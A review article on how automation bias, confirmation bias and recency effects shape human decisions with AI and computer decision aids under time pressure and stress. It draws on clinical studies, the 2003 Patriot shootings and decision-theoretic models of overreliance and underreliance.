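# Automation bias, confirmation bias and recency bias in people who use AI decision aids under stress

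## What decision aids, cognitive biases and stress are

Automation bias, confirmation bias and recency bias are three ways people who take advice from a computer can misjudge a case. Automation bias means accepting the computer's output instead of checking the evidence. Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighting evidence so that it favours what one already believes. Recency bias, which psychologists more often call the recency effect, means giving the same information more weight when it comes later. Doctors, pilots and many others now make decisions with computer advice, often in a hurry, and a common claim is that stress makes all three biases worse.

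Suppose a 52-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and the doctor has a few minutes before the next ambulance arrives. The hospital's software calculates his HEART score from five items: history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Each item earns 0, 1 or 2 points. *Real-time AI prediction for major adverse cardiac events in emergency department patients* reports that the original 2008 version advised immediate discharge at 0 to 3 points, observation in hospital at 4 to 6, and early invasive treatment at 7 or more. The man scores 3 and the screen shows "low risk", so the doctor sends him home, but he returns two days later with a heart attack.

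If this was automation bias, the doctor saw the words "low risk" and looked no further. She never opened the ECG tracing, which was one click away and showed a change that someone had entered as normal.

Confirmation bias would have started before she saw the score. When the man mentioned that he had spent the weekend moving furniture, she would have decided that he had strained a muscle. She would then have asked which movements hurt, but not whether the pain came on when he climbed stairs, and taken the score as proof that she was right. If the screen had shown "high risk", she would have suspected a typing mistake.

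With a recency effect, she may have looked at all the information but based her decision on the score because it came last, after the man had told her about pain spreading to his jaw. The effect can also reach across patients, when a recent case influences how a clinician judges the next one. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a scoping review from 2025, notes that such memories can lead to opposite errors. A physician who sees heart attacks all week may mistake a torn aorta for another heart attack, while a physician who once missed a torn aorta may suspect it too readily.

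The discharge and the chart look the same in all three versions. To tell the versions apart, one has to change one feature of the case, keep the rest the same, and see whether the decision changes.

| Change to the case | Automation bias | Confirmation bias | Recency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows "high risk" | She admits him | She doubts the score and sends him home | She admits him, if the score still comes last |
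| She suspects his heart from the start | She sends him home on the score | She discounts the score and looks for more signs of heart trouble | She sends him home, if the score still comes last |
| The score comes first, his account of the pain last | She sends him home | She sends him home, if she still believes in the strained muscle | She admits him |

Only the last change separates automation bias from a recency effect. The first change isn't enough to show automation bias, because a careful, unbiased doctor would often admit the man too if a reliable score changed to high. One also needs to know what this doctor checked, which the hospital's software may have logged. The biases can also combine, since a score that arrives early may create the belief that the doctor then defends.

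### Decision aids and the moment of advice

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, an estimate or an alert and leaves the decision to that person. These systems vary widely. A cockpit display warns a pilot of a failing engine, prescribing software flags two drugs that react badly together, a risk score expresses a patient's risk as a number, and a chatbot answers typed questions in paragraphs and can take follow-up questions. An aid that gives alerts can mislead even when it gives none, because a pilot may take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well.

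The definition excludes systems that make the decision themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes the AI adviser as the most widely used arrangement and contrasts it with one in which the AI decides and a person supervises. The distinction is less clear in a busy department, because a doctor who approves every score without looking at the patient is in effect leaving the decision to the AI.

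An aid's output may also reflect the user's own opinion. In *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied six emergency departments of one American health system. The treating doctors entered every item of the HEART score themselves except the troponin result, including a grade for how suspicious the patient's history sounded. A doctor who has already decided that the patient has a strained muscle will tend to grade the history as harmless, so a "low risk" result partly reflects her first impression.

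Designers can show the advice before the person makes a judgement (advice-first) or after it (judgement-first). *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* uses an advice-first design that is close to the simplest possible. Participants looked for broken bones in images labelled "AI: Fractured" or "AI: Not fractured" and pressed one key to agree or another to disagree. After a delay that varied from trial to trial, they saw a message to respond faster. In a judgement-first design, the person commits to an answer, sees the advice, then decides again. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) read a profile of someone, predicted one of two outcomes and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they made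 another prediction and rated their confidence again.

Researchers like the judgement-first design because the difference between a person's answers before and after the advice measures what the advice changed. The advice-first design does not record what the person would have thought alone, so the experimenter needs other cases or other people without the aid for comparison, and usually compares averages. But asking for a first answer may itself change behaviour, because the person then has a position to defend.

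People also seem to rely on AI more when they see its advice before judging the case themselves. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), summarising experiments from before 2025, reports that advice-first users decided faster and felt more confident, while judgement-first work helped to reduce overreliance, which means following advice that should have been rejected. The newer summary in *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for emergency medical services, similarly reports that people relied more on the AI's suggestion when they had little time to look at the case before seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) objects to using AI as an adviser at all, because the person must then sort good advice from bad, and proposes that the person and the AI assess each case independently.

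The chest-pain case doesn't fit either arrangement neatly, because the doctor has met the patient and has some opinion of his condition, but nobody asked her to write it down before the score appeared.

### What makes an error a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard, meaning that the errors lean one way over many cases. The man's heart attack, taken alone, is therefore very weak evidence of bias. Wang and colleagues followed 33,392 patients with HEART scores under 4. Doctors discharged 31,291 of them, and within 30 days 80 of those discharged (0.26%, or about one in 390) had died, had a heart attack or undergone a procedure to open or bypass a heart artery. Even a doctor who checks everything and rightly agrees with the score will, over a long enough career, send home a patient who comes back with a heart attack.

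Doctors overrode the low score and admitted 2,101 patients (6.3%), of whom 1.90% had one of the same events. After adjustment for the score, age, other illnesses and hospital site, their odds of an event were about five times those of discharged patients. Wang and colleagues conclude that clinical judgement added information to the score. This is probably right, but the fivefold figure overstates how much it added, because 29 of the 40 events among admitted patients were artery procedures, which can result from the tests that follow an admission. Heart attacks were about equally rare in both groups. Death was more common among admitted patients, with 10 deaths against 20 in a discharged group fifteen times as large. About 98% of overrides were followed by no event, so a reviewer who read those charts one at a time, knowing the outcome, could call nearly every one a needless admission.

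The other half of the definition is the standard that decisions are judged against. For order effects, the standard can be that the same facts should lead to the same decision in any order. But later facts are sometimes better, and preferring them for that reason is not recency bias. When patients had several troponin tests, for example, Wang and colleagues used the last value for the score because heart damage may take time to show up in the blood.

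For the weight that a score deserves, the usual standard is Bayes' rule, against which *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* sets physicians' habits of anchoring, confirmation and "last case bias". In its simplest form the rule reads:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a low score is the share of patients with coming heart trouble who get a low score, divided by the share of patients without it who do. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cost Savings from Emergency Department Chest Pain Patient Evaluation* gives the HEART score a pooled sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of about 50%. So 4% of the patients in trouble score low, against 50% of the rest, and the ratio is 0.04 / 0.50 = 0.08. A doctor who put the man's risk at 10% beforehand should now put it at about 0.9%. A doctor who had good reason to start at 40%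 should still be at about 5%, which is far too high for a discharge with an easy mind. The two can read the same "low risk", respond differently, and both be right. (The sum assumes that the starting figure does not already rest on the history and ECG that went into the score. Otherwise the doctor counts them twice.)

Without a standard for the right decision, a study can find a systematic change in people's decisions but cannot show whether the change is an error. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, examined 416,720 visits for shortness of breath at American veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. The study did not involve an AI aid. In the ten days after a doctor had diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, that doctor tested later patients for clots more often, by 1.4 percentage points on an average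 of 9.0%. Ly found no significant change over the following 50 days. A diagnosis of collapsed lung, which should not bring clots to mind, had no such effect. The increase in testing is systematic and seems to reflect the influence of a recent case, but Ly could not determine whether the doctors now tested too much or had tested too little before.

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) compares how often doctors tested for clots with how often patients had them. It covers 108,019 visits by patients with known heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1% of visits, the triage note, written before the doctor came in, mentioned the heart failure. Doctors tested for clots in 8.8% of visits with that mention and 13.4% of those without it. They ordered the blood test for heart failure more often when the note mentioned it, in 78.0% of visits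 against 71.1%. The share of patients found to have a clot within 30 days was nearly the same in both groups, 1.2% and 1.1%. The mention affected which tests doctors ordered but carried no detectable information about clots, so the difference can be called a bias with more confidence. Ly and colleagues call it anchoring, a judgement that stays too close to what one saw first, but they allow that the patients' own accounts of their illness, rather than the note, may have influenced the doctors. A "low risk" score on a screen could affect testing in the same way, although a decent score does carry information about risk.

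### Four things that go by the name of stress

The doctor in the chest-pain case is under stress in the everyday sense, but the word covers four conditions that can occur separately. She may have a time limit, such as four minutes to decide, which becomes time pressure when it is short enough to change how she decides. She may have a heavy workload, such as eleven other patients and a ringing telephone, without a deadline on any one decision. The stakes may be high, because a wrong discharge could kill the man. And she may be experiencing acute stress, a short-term bodily and mental response to threat or to demands that seem more than she can handle.

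Psychologists usually produce the bodily response to stress with the Trier Social Stress Test, which Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015), in *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, describe as a mock job interview. The test measurably raises cortisol, a hormone, and the activity of the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action. In the version used in *Stress effects on framed decisions*, participants prepared and gave a five-minute speech before two deliberately distant committee members, then did five minutes of mental arithmetic, believing that a camera was recording them for later analysis. The comparison group spoke and did easier sums alone in a room.

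People respond differently to the same emergency. *From 911 to Hospital* emphasizes the clinician's appraisal, meaning whether she thinks she can handle the situation. It also distinguishes the short-term response to an emergency from the chronic strain and accumulated trauma of years in emergency work.

Treating time pressure, high stakes, workload and mood as one thing can hide opposing effects. A time limit leaves people less time for a decision, but high stakes may lead them to take longer. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who believed their diagnoses had higher stakes spent longer on them with AI support than a low-stakes group did. Workload and mood also need separate measures. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, measured perceived workload with one questionnaire and emotional state with another. Positive feeling fell over the session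 in every group, whereas perceived workload did not differ between people who had advice from an AI, advice from humans, or no advice.

Claims about stress and automation bias are often claims about time pressure. For example, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on which medical software it will oversee, states that automation bias increases in situations that require urgent action, because the user does not have time to consider other information. The footnote cites one conference paper, from 2004. Time also affects which software the FDA oversees. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules on certain software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events for a clinician to consider, but it will still oversee the same software when the prediction is for an event in the next 24 hours.

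Most experiments with AI aids likewise vary only the time limit. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, uses the term "time stress" although its only stressor was a time limit, and acknowledges that the way it simulated time pressure may have affected its results. *Raising the Stakes* is one exception. Experiments that give people AI advice after the Trier test are hard to find.

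## Automation bias and the errors it causes

The American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in research on how pilots use cockpit computers. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition they published with colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition is about how people decide. A doctor who reads an aid's "low risk" score and never opens the ECG therefore shows automation bias even if the score is right, although the habit does harm only when the aid is wrong.

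A person makes a commission error by acting on an aid's wrong advice, and an omission error by missing a problem the aid did not flag. For example, a pilot makes an omission error if an engine is losing oil pressure but the pilot doesn't notice because the warning light stays dark and they never read the gauge that shows the loss. The pilot makes a commission error if the light comes on when the engine is healthy and they shut it down without checking the gauge.

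The chest-pain discharge was a commission error because the screen showed "low risk". If the software had flagged only high-risk patients and had not flagged this man, the same discharge would have been an omission error. How often each error occurs therefore depends partly on what designers choose to display when the software finds nothing, which makes systems hard to compare.

In a 1998 simulator experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed experienced pilots a false engine-fire message that no other instrument supported. The pilots shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would not do so on such a message alone. Many also remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had not produced. Omission errors are common in cockpits too. In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, Goddard (2012) cites a 1997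 aviation study with an omission rate of 55%.

Clinicians have made commission errors with real patients. *Black Box Warning* (2023) describes an older study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

But wrong advice doesn't always mislead people. Goddard describes a 2001 study in which the researcher found no automation bias with software that marks suspicious spots on medical images. The software's false marks were mostly on spots that the people reading the images did not find suspicious, so the marks were easy to dismiss. An aid may be most dangerous when its mistakes resemble those a person would make.

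### Complacency and attention

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both in terms of attention. In a typical complacency experiment, a participant must steer, manage fuel and check an automatic engine monitor at the same time. Steering and fuel need constant action while the monitor seems to need none, so the participant checks it less. Each period without a failure makes this seem justified, and attention drops further. When the monitor does fail, the participant often misses the failure, whereas someone with only the engine to watch usually catches it.

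Automation bias can occur even when people have no competing task. A doctor whose only task is reading ECGs can still accept a wrong computer reading. It can also occur when people look at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey describe experiments in which some people opened every display they needed to tell that a diagnosis was wrong, then accepted it anyway. In the chest-pain case, a software log showing that the doctor had opened the ECG would therefore not prove that she had understood what it showed.

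According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. The paper adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, as the HEART score did.

People may monitor a more reliable aid less carefully. Goddard cites experiments in which this happened with aids that were highly but not perfectly reliable. A missed fault does not prove complacency, however, because someone who checks a dependable system at sensible intervals will also miss a few faults.

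### Negative consultations and the 26% figure

Counting how often people agree with wrong advice overstates automation bias, since some of them would have made the same mistake alone. Goddard considers negative consultations the clearest measure. These are cases in which a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. To identify them, a study must record each person's answer before showing the advice.

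Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare. Their review appeared online in 2011 and in a journal issue of 2012, so later papers cite it under either year. Goddard's thesis sets out the evidence at greater length. Of its 74 studies, four with similar designs reported negative consultations, at rates between 6% and 11% of cases:

| Study | Negative consultations | What else changed |
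|---|---|---|
| Friedman, 1999 | 6% | The correct diagnosis was gained in 12% of cases |
| Westbrook, 2005 | 7% | Correct answers rose from 29% to 50% |
| Berner, 2003 | 8% (21 of 272) | |
| McKibbon, 2006 | 11% | |

The aid did more good than harm in the two studies for which Goddard gives both figures. None of the four studies controlled for people changing their minds on a second look. McKibbon also let clinicians choose their own electronic sources, which is closer to a library search than to advice from a decision aid.

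The percentages look small partly because they are shares of all cases, including those in which the clinician's first answer was already wrong. In Westbrook's study, only 29% of first answers were correct. If 7% of all cases were negative consultations, clinicians changed about a quarter of their correct first answers to wrong ones.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) published enough detail in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* to show how much the choice of denominator matters. In 2023 and 2024 they showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums, each for 30 seconds, and asked whether the ear was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind the drum. The participants then saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities from a fictitious AI. For three photographs, the highest probability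 was for a wrong diagnosis.

Those three photographs produced 777 pairs of answers. The first answer was right in 322 pairs, and in 174 of these the second was wrong. These 174 negative consultations were 3% of all answers in the experiment, 22% of answers given with wrong advice, and 54% of right first answers that were followed by wrong advice. The 3% is the one to compare with Goddard's range. The 54% better reflects how often a wrong aid misleads someone who had the right answer, which is what most people want to know.

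Even the 54% includes some people who would have changed their minds anyway. When the AI was right, participants still abandoned 284 of 3,132 right answers (9%). That comparison is rough, because the counts imply 78% accuracy with right advice, while Hedman and colleagues report 83% elsewhere in the paper. The counts for wrong advice match the reported accuracy.

The often-quoted 26% is a different measure, the increase in the risk of a wrong decision when people get wrong advice rather than none. Later papers credit it to different works. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019), for example, dates Goddard's 6 to 11% range to 2012 and her 26% to 2014. But Goddard's 2014 paper reports an experiment on prescribing, and the calculation behind the 26% already appears in her April 2012 thesis.

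Across four pooled experiments from 1995 to 2009, clinicians given wrong computer output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for clinicians without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), a relative increase of 26%, or about 12 percentage points. This increase applies only when the aid is wrong, so it doesn't show whether the aid does more harm than good overall.

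The calculation has weaknesses that the quotations leave out. Three of the experiments concerned ECGs, but the fourth compared nurses checking computer-generated drug orders with nurses checking handwritten ones, so it did not compare advice with no advice. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because 30 doctors produced all 360 readings in one experiment, and readings by the same doctor are not independent. Goddard called the analysis small and indicative.

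### The mammography experiment

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and gave them suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

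The first figure in each pair comes from mammograms on which the radiologists had correct advice, so it does not show how well they would do alone. The gap of 60 points among inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. It may also include a difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms.

In the eardrum experiment, Hedman and colleagues also recorded participants' answers without advice. With the AI, participants were right on 83% of the photographs with right advice and 25% of those with wrong advice, a gap of 58 percentage points. Without it, they were right on 67% of the first group and 41% of the second, so 26 points of the gap arose because the second group was harder. Right advice raised accuracy by 16 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 16 points, less than a third of the gap.

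The order of the suggestions also limits the mammography result. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a good reason to trust the system before it made a mistake. A reader who met an early mistake might have checked more. After those ten, the system was wrong on 30% of mammograms. Such frequent errors could have made readers suspicious, in which case the study understates how readily they would follow an aid that errs once in a hundred cases. Or the error-free start could have made readers trust the system more than they would trust most real aids, in which case the study overstates their willingness to follow it. The data cannot separate these effects, so the percentages should not be applied to a screening clinic. An incorrect category is also not necessarily a missed cancer, since it may be one step too high or too low.

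Experience seems to help only partly. In the eardrum experiment, accuracy on the photographs with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36% among the most experienced participants, who had at least 11 years of clinical work, and from 35% to 17% among students. The most experienced group still ended with more right answers, but its accuracy fell by about as much as the students' did.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, includes the mammography experiment among its nine main studies. It grades simulated reading experiments as a signal for further research, not as a demonstrated effect. This grade is fair for the size of the effect. There is much better support for the claim that wrong suggestions can change experts' readings, since this also happens in experiments that compare aided with unaided readings.

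### Wrong answers from language models

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, often with reasons, and users can decide whether to ask for it. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomized trial of the effects of wrong advice from a language model. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical sources. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for one group and inserted errors into three of the six for the other.

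*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that blinded assessors scored the doctors' reasoning at 84.9% on average in the error-free group and 73.3% in the group given errors in three of the six cases, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. If the errors did no harm in the three cases without them, the raw difference in correct first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points in the three cases with them. The effect on doctors who read the wrong recommendations may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

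The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The researchers planted the errors, so the trial does not measure how often a current model makes them. It does show that the course did not fully protect the doctors. The course may still have helped, but the trial cannot test this because every doctor had taken it.

Evidence from ordinary care is more reassuring, but it does not directly test whether doctors catch a chatbot's errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot. But if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have concluded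 anyway, the notes would look alike even if some doctors had stopped thinking for themselves. Only cases in which the chatbot was wrong could show whether they had.

Patients and doctors can also avoid a wrong answer by admitting that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI affects this willingness. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions on which their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first four experiments participants could ask for the model's answer, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants also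 gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, stored model answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4, automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
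| 4, automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Failing to admit ignorance would not reduce the number of right answers, so some people with AI must have given wrong answers to questions that they could have got right alone. In the second experiment, which measured confidence, people with AI averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it. Experiments by Shaw and Nave, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, also found lower accuracy and higher confidence with AI, but did not record how often people declined to answer.

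Financial incentives made people more careful. In the third experiment, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, they asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They still answered far too often. Under the payment rule, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it.

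These results could reflect sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they cannot, because the advice was usually wrong. The participants had no information about the model's accuracy, and a person who has had good answers from chatbots before could reasonably expect another. The researchers also found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest of the six questions. The experiments do show that people treated an answer of unknown quality as though it settled the matter, and moved much further towards it than the third of the way that people typically move towards a human adviser's answer. It remains untested whether "I don't know" responses disappear to the same extent when the advice is usually right. The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM Think interviewed Capraro in July 2026.

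Whether this counts as automation bias depends on what the participants could have checked. Unlike a radiologist with the mammogram on screen, they did not have the films in front of them, and the researchers did not record whether anyone searched elsewhere.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

What people could have checked is hardest to determine in the case of Patriot, an American air defence system that writers on automation often cite. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them. Depending on the mode, a crew approves each launch or the system fires by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

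On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. To the Patriot crew, this meant a missile was coming at them. In its accident summary on Tornado ZG710, the British Ministry of Defence (2004) states that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that they fired in self-defence. It also criticises the computer's rules for recognising such missiles, which were broad because they covered many types from around the world and nobody had narrowed them to the threat from Iraq.

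Patriot sends a radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply with a code, but the Tornado sent no recognised reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of reply. Its full communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily compare their information with that of other units. They could still have examined the object's speed, height and path on their own display, or waited. The ministry judged in its summary that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but waiting would have seemed reckless to a crew who believed that a missile was a minute away.

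On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the launchers were on standby when a headquarters officer ordered the crew to make them ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready, without a further decision by the crew. If this account is right, automation bias may explain why people believed in the missile, but not the launch, because Patriot was no longer acting as a decision aid when it fired. The people involved seem to have misunderstood what their order would do.

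In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew would have no time to consider each target. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. By Bayes' rule, crews should have doubted an alarm even from a fairly accurate classifier, because real missiles were so rare. Their training gave them little reason to do so and, according to the British summary, had not focused on recognising false alarms.

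John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootings, puts more weight on the operators' state of mind. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he blames uncritical trust in the automation, but also the army for giving inexperienced crews too little training to question it. Automation bias is a plausible part of the explanation for the Tornado shooting, since the crew accepted a classification they might have doubted, but it is probably not the main part. A careful crew that received no reply from the aircraft, had the same poor communications and had the same minute to decide could well have fired too.

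## When following the machine is sensible and when it is a bias

A person who makes a mistake by following advice may still have chosen the best policy available. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person working alone is right in 80. If she always follows the aid, she makes 10 commission errors, compared with 20 errors on her own. If her mistakes are independent of the aid's, she would have been right on her own in 8 of the 10 cases the aid got wrong, and a study that recorded her first answers would count those 8 as negative consultations. But the aid would also correct 18 of her own 20 mistakes, so a study that reported only the negative consultations would make a sensible user look careless.

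She could do better still if she overrode the aid in the right cases. With two options and equally serious mistakes, overriding helps only when the aid is more likely wrong than right, given everything she can see. Disagreeing with the aid is not enough, because it is right in 69% of their disagreements. The aid is right and she is wrong in 18% of all cases (0.9 × 0.2), while she is right and the aid is wrong in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). To override it, she needs unusually strong evidence in the case at hand, enough to make her more than 90% sure of her own answer before she considers the advice.

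The threshold moves when one mistake is worse than the other. If sending home a patient who is about to have a heart attack is 50 times as bad as admitting a healthy one, a doctor should override a "low risk" result whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 2%, even though the result is probably right. With three or more options, advice can be the best choice even when it is probably wrong, because a diagnosis with a 40% chance of being right is better than either of two alternatives with 30% each.

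### When to check

Often the person can look for more evidence before she decides. Checking an aid's output is worthwhile when

chance the aid is wrong × chance the check reveals and corrects the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a fuller version that subtracts the cost of redoing the task from the loss avoided and lets the worker choose how hard to check. More effort finds more errors, but with diminishing returns and at a rising cost, so the best choice may be a partial check. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) has a simpler version, in which a person should verify an answer if its reliability is at most 1 − (cost of checking / loss from an error). If a check costs $3 and an error costs $100, the person should verify any answer that is at most 97% reliable.

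A deadline can change whether it is sensible to follow the aid without checking. Suppose a clerk has two hours to decide which of 30 invoices to pay. She needs one minute to read an invoice with the aid's recommendation, and three more to check it against the firm's records. The aid is wrong on 10% of invoices, a check reveals and corrects 80% of its errors, and a wrong decision costs the firm 100 dollars. A check therefore saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 dollars on average. If her time is worth a dollar a minute, each check costs 3 dollars, so she should check all 30 invoices, and she has just enough time to do so.

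Now her manager wants the decisions in one hour. Reading takes 30 minutes, which leaves time for ten checks. An eleventh would take the three minutes she needs for three other invoices, which would then miss the deadline. Suppose each missed invoice costs the firm 30 dollars, while following the aid unchecked costs 10 dollars on average. Missing the three invoices would cost 60 dollars more than following the aid on them, and the eleventh check would save only 8. Her best policy is to check ten invoices, preferably those on which the aid is most likely to be wrong, and follow the aid on the rest. Her expected commission errors rise from 0.6 to 2.2, although she has reasoned correctly. A researcher who compared only the error counts might conclude that time pressure had made her biased.

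The same rule can show that a failure to check is hard to defend. In the chest-pain case, the ECG was one click away. Wang and colleagues found one serious event in about 390 low-risk discharges. If a ten-second look at the ECG would reveal one in ten of those, doctors would spend about 11 hours looking for each event they caught, which is cheap for a possible heart attack. (The doctors in that study had entered the ECG item themselves, so the risk for a doctor who never looks is probably higher.)

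People seem to respond to the effort and rewards involved in checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference to how often people accepted wrong predictions. In harder mazes, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, people accepted fewer wrong predictions when they had an explanation. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to check or a correct answer paid more. Marcoccia and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of payment in their experiments. These results show that people partly choose how much to rely on an aid, but they don't show that people make this choice well.

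Even a worker who chooses well for herself may check an AI's work less than is best for her employer. In the default example of Huang and colleagues, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker, and 26 units more to the institution. If doing the task herself takes effort that she values at 2.5 units, and she is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile to her, she benefits from handing the task to the AI. She loses 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units but saves 2.5. The institution loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 units and gains only 0.75 from her lighter workload. Huang and colleagues also show that a tiny difference in skill at finding errors can switch a worker between ways of working. These results come from a model, but they suggest why some overreliance may persist even after people fully understand an aid's limits.

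Advice can also stop a rational person from gathering useful evidence. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models someone who updates her beliefs correctly after AI advice and then decides how much more evidence to gather. If she investigates less because of the advice, the expected quality of her decision can fall when there are three or more possibilities, but not when there are only two, such as a broken bone or no broken bone. In one example, a treatment greatly helps severe cases, slightly helps low-risk cases and harms patients with a third condition. The advice can make a doctor sure enough to stop testing, even though the tests she would have run without it would have led to better treatment. Stopping is rational given the effort that testing takes her, but her patients do worse on average.

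### Overreliance and underreliance

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting advice that one should have followed. It is hard to define which advice that is. Vasconcelos and colleagues go by the outcome, so accepting a wrong prediction is overreliance and rejecting a right one is underreliance. This makes errors easy to count, but it also means that a person who always follows an aid that is right 90% of the time overrelies in ten of every hundred cases, even if she had no way to tell which ten were wrong.

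Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction in the usual definition of overreliance, which counts accepting an AI's wrong recommendations as relying on it too much. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they appear to rely on it too little. Yet in some of the same experiments, most of their losses come from accepting wrong recommendations. Guo and colleagues instead measure how often people follow the AI when its answer differs from their own. People overrely if they follow it more often in these cases than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would, and underrely if they follow it less often.

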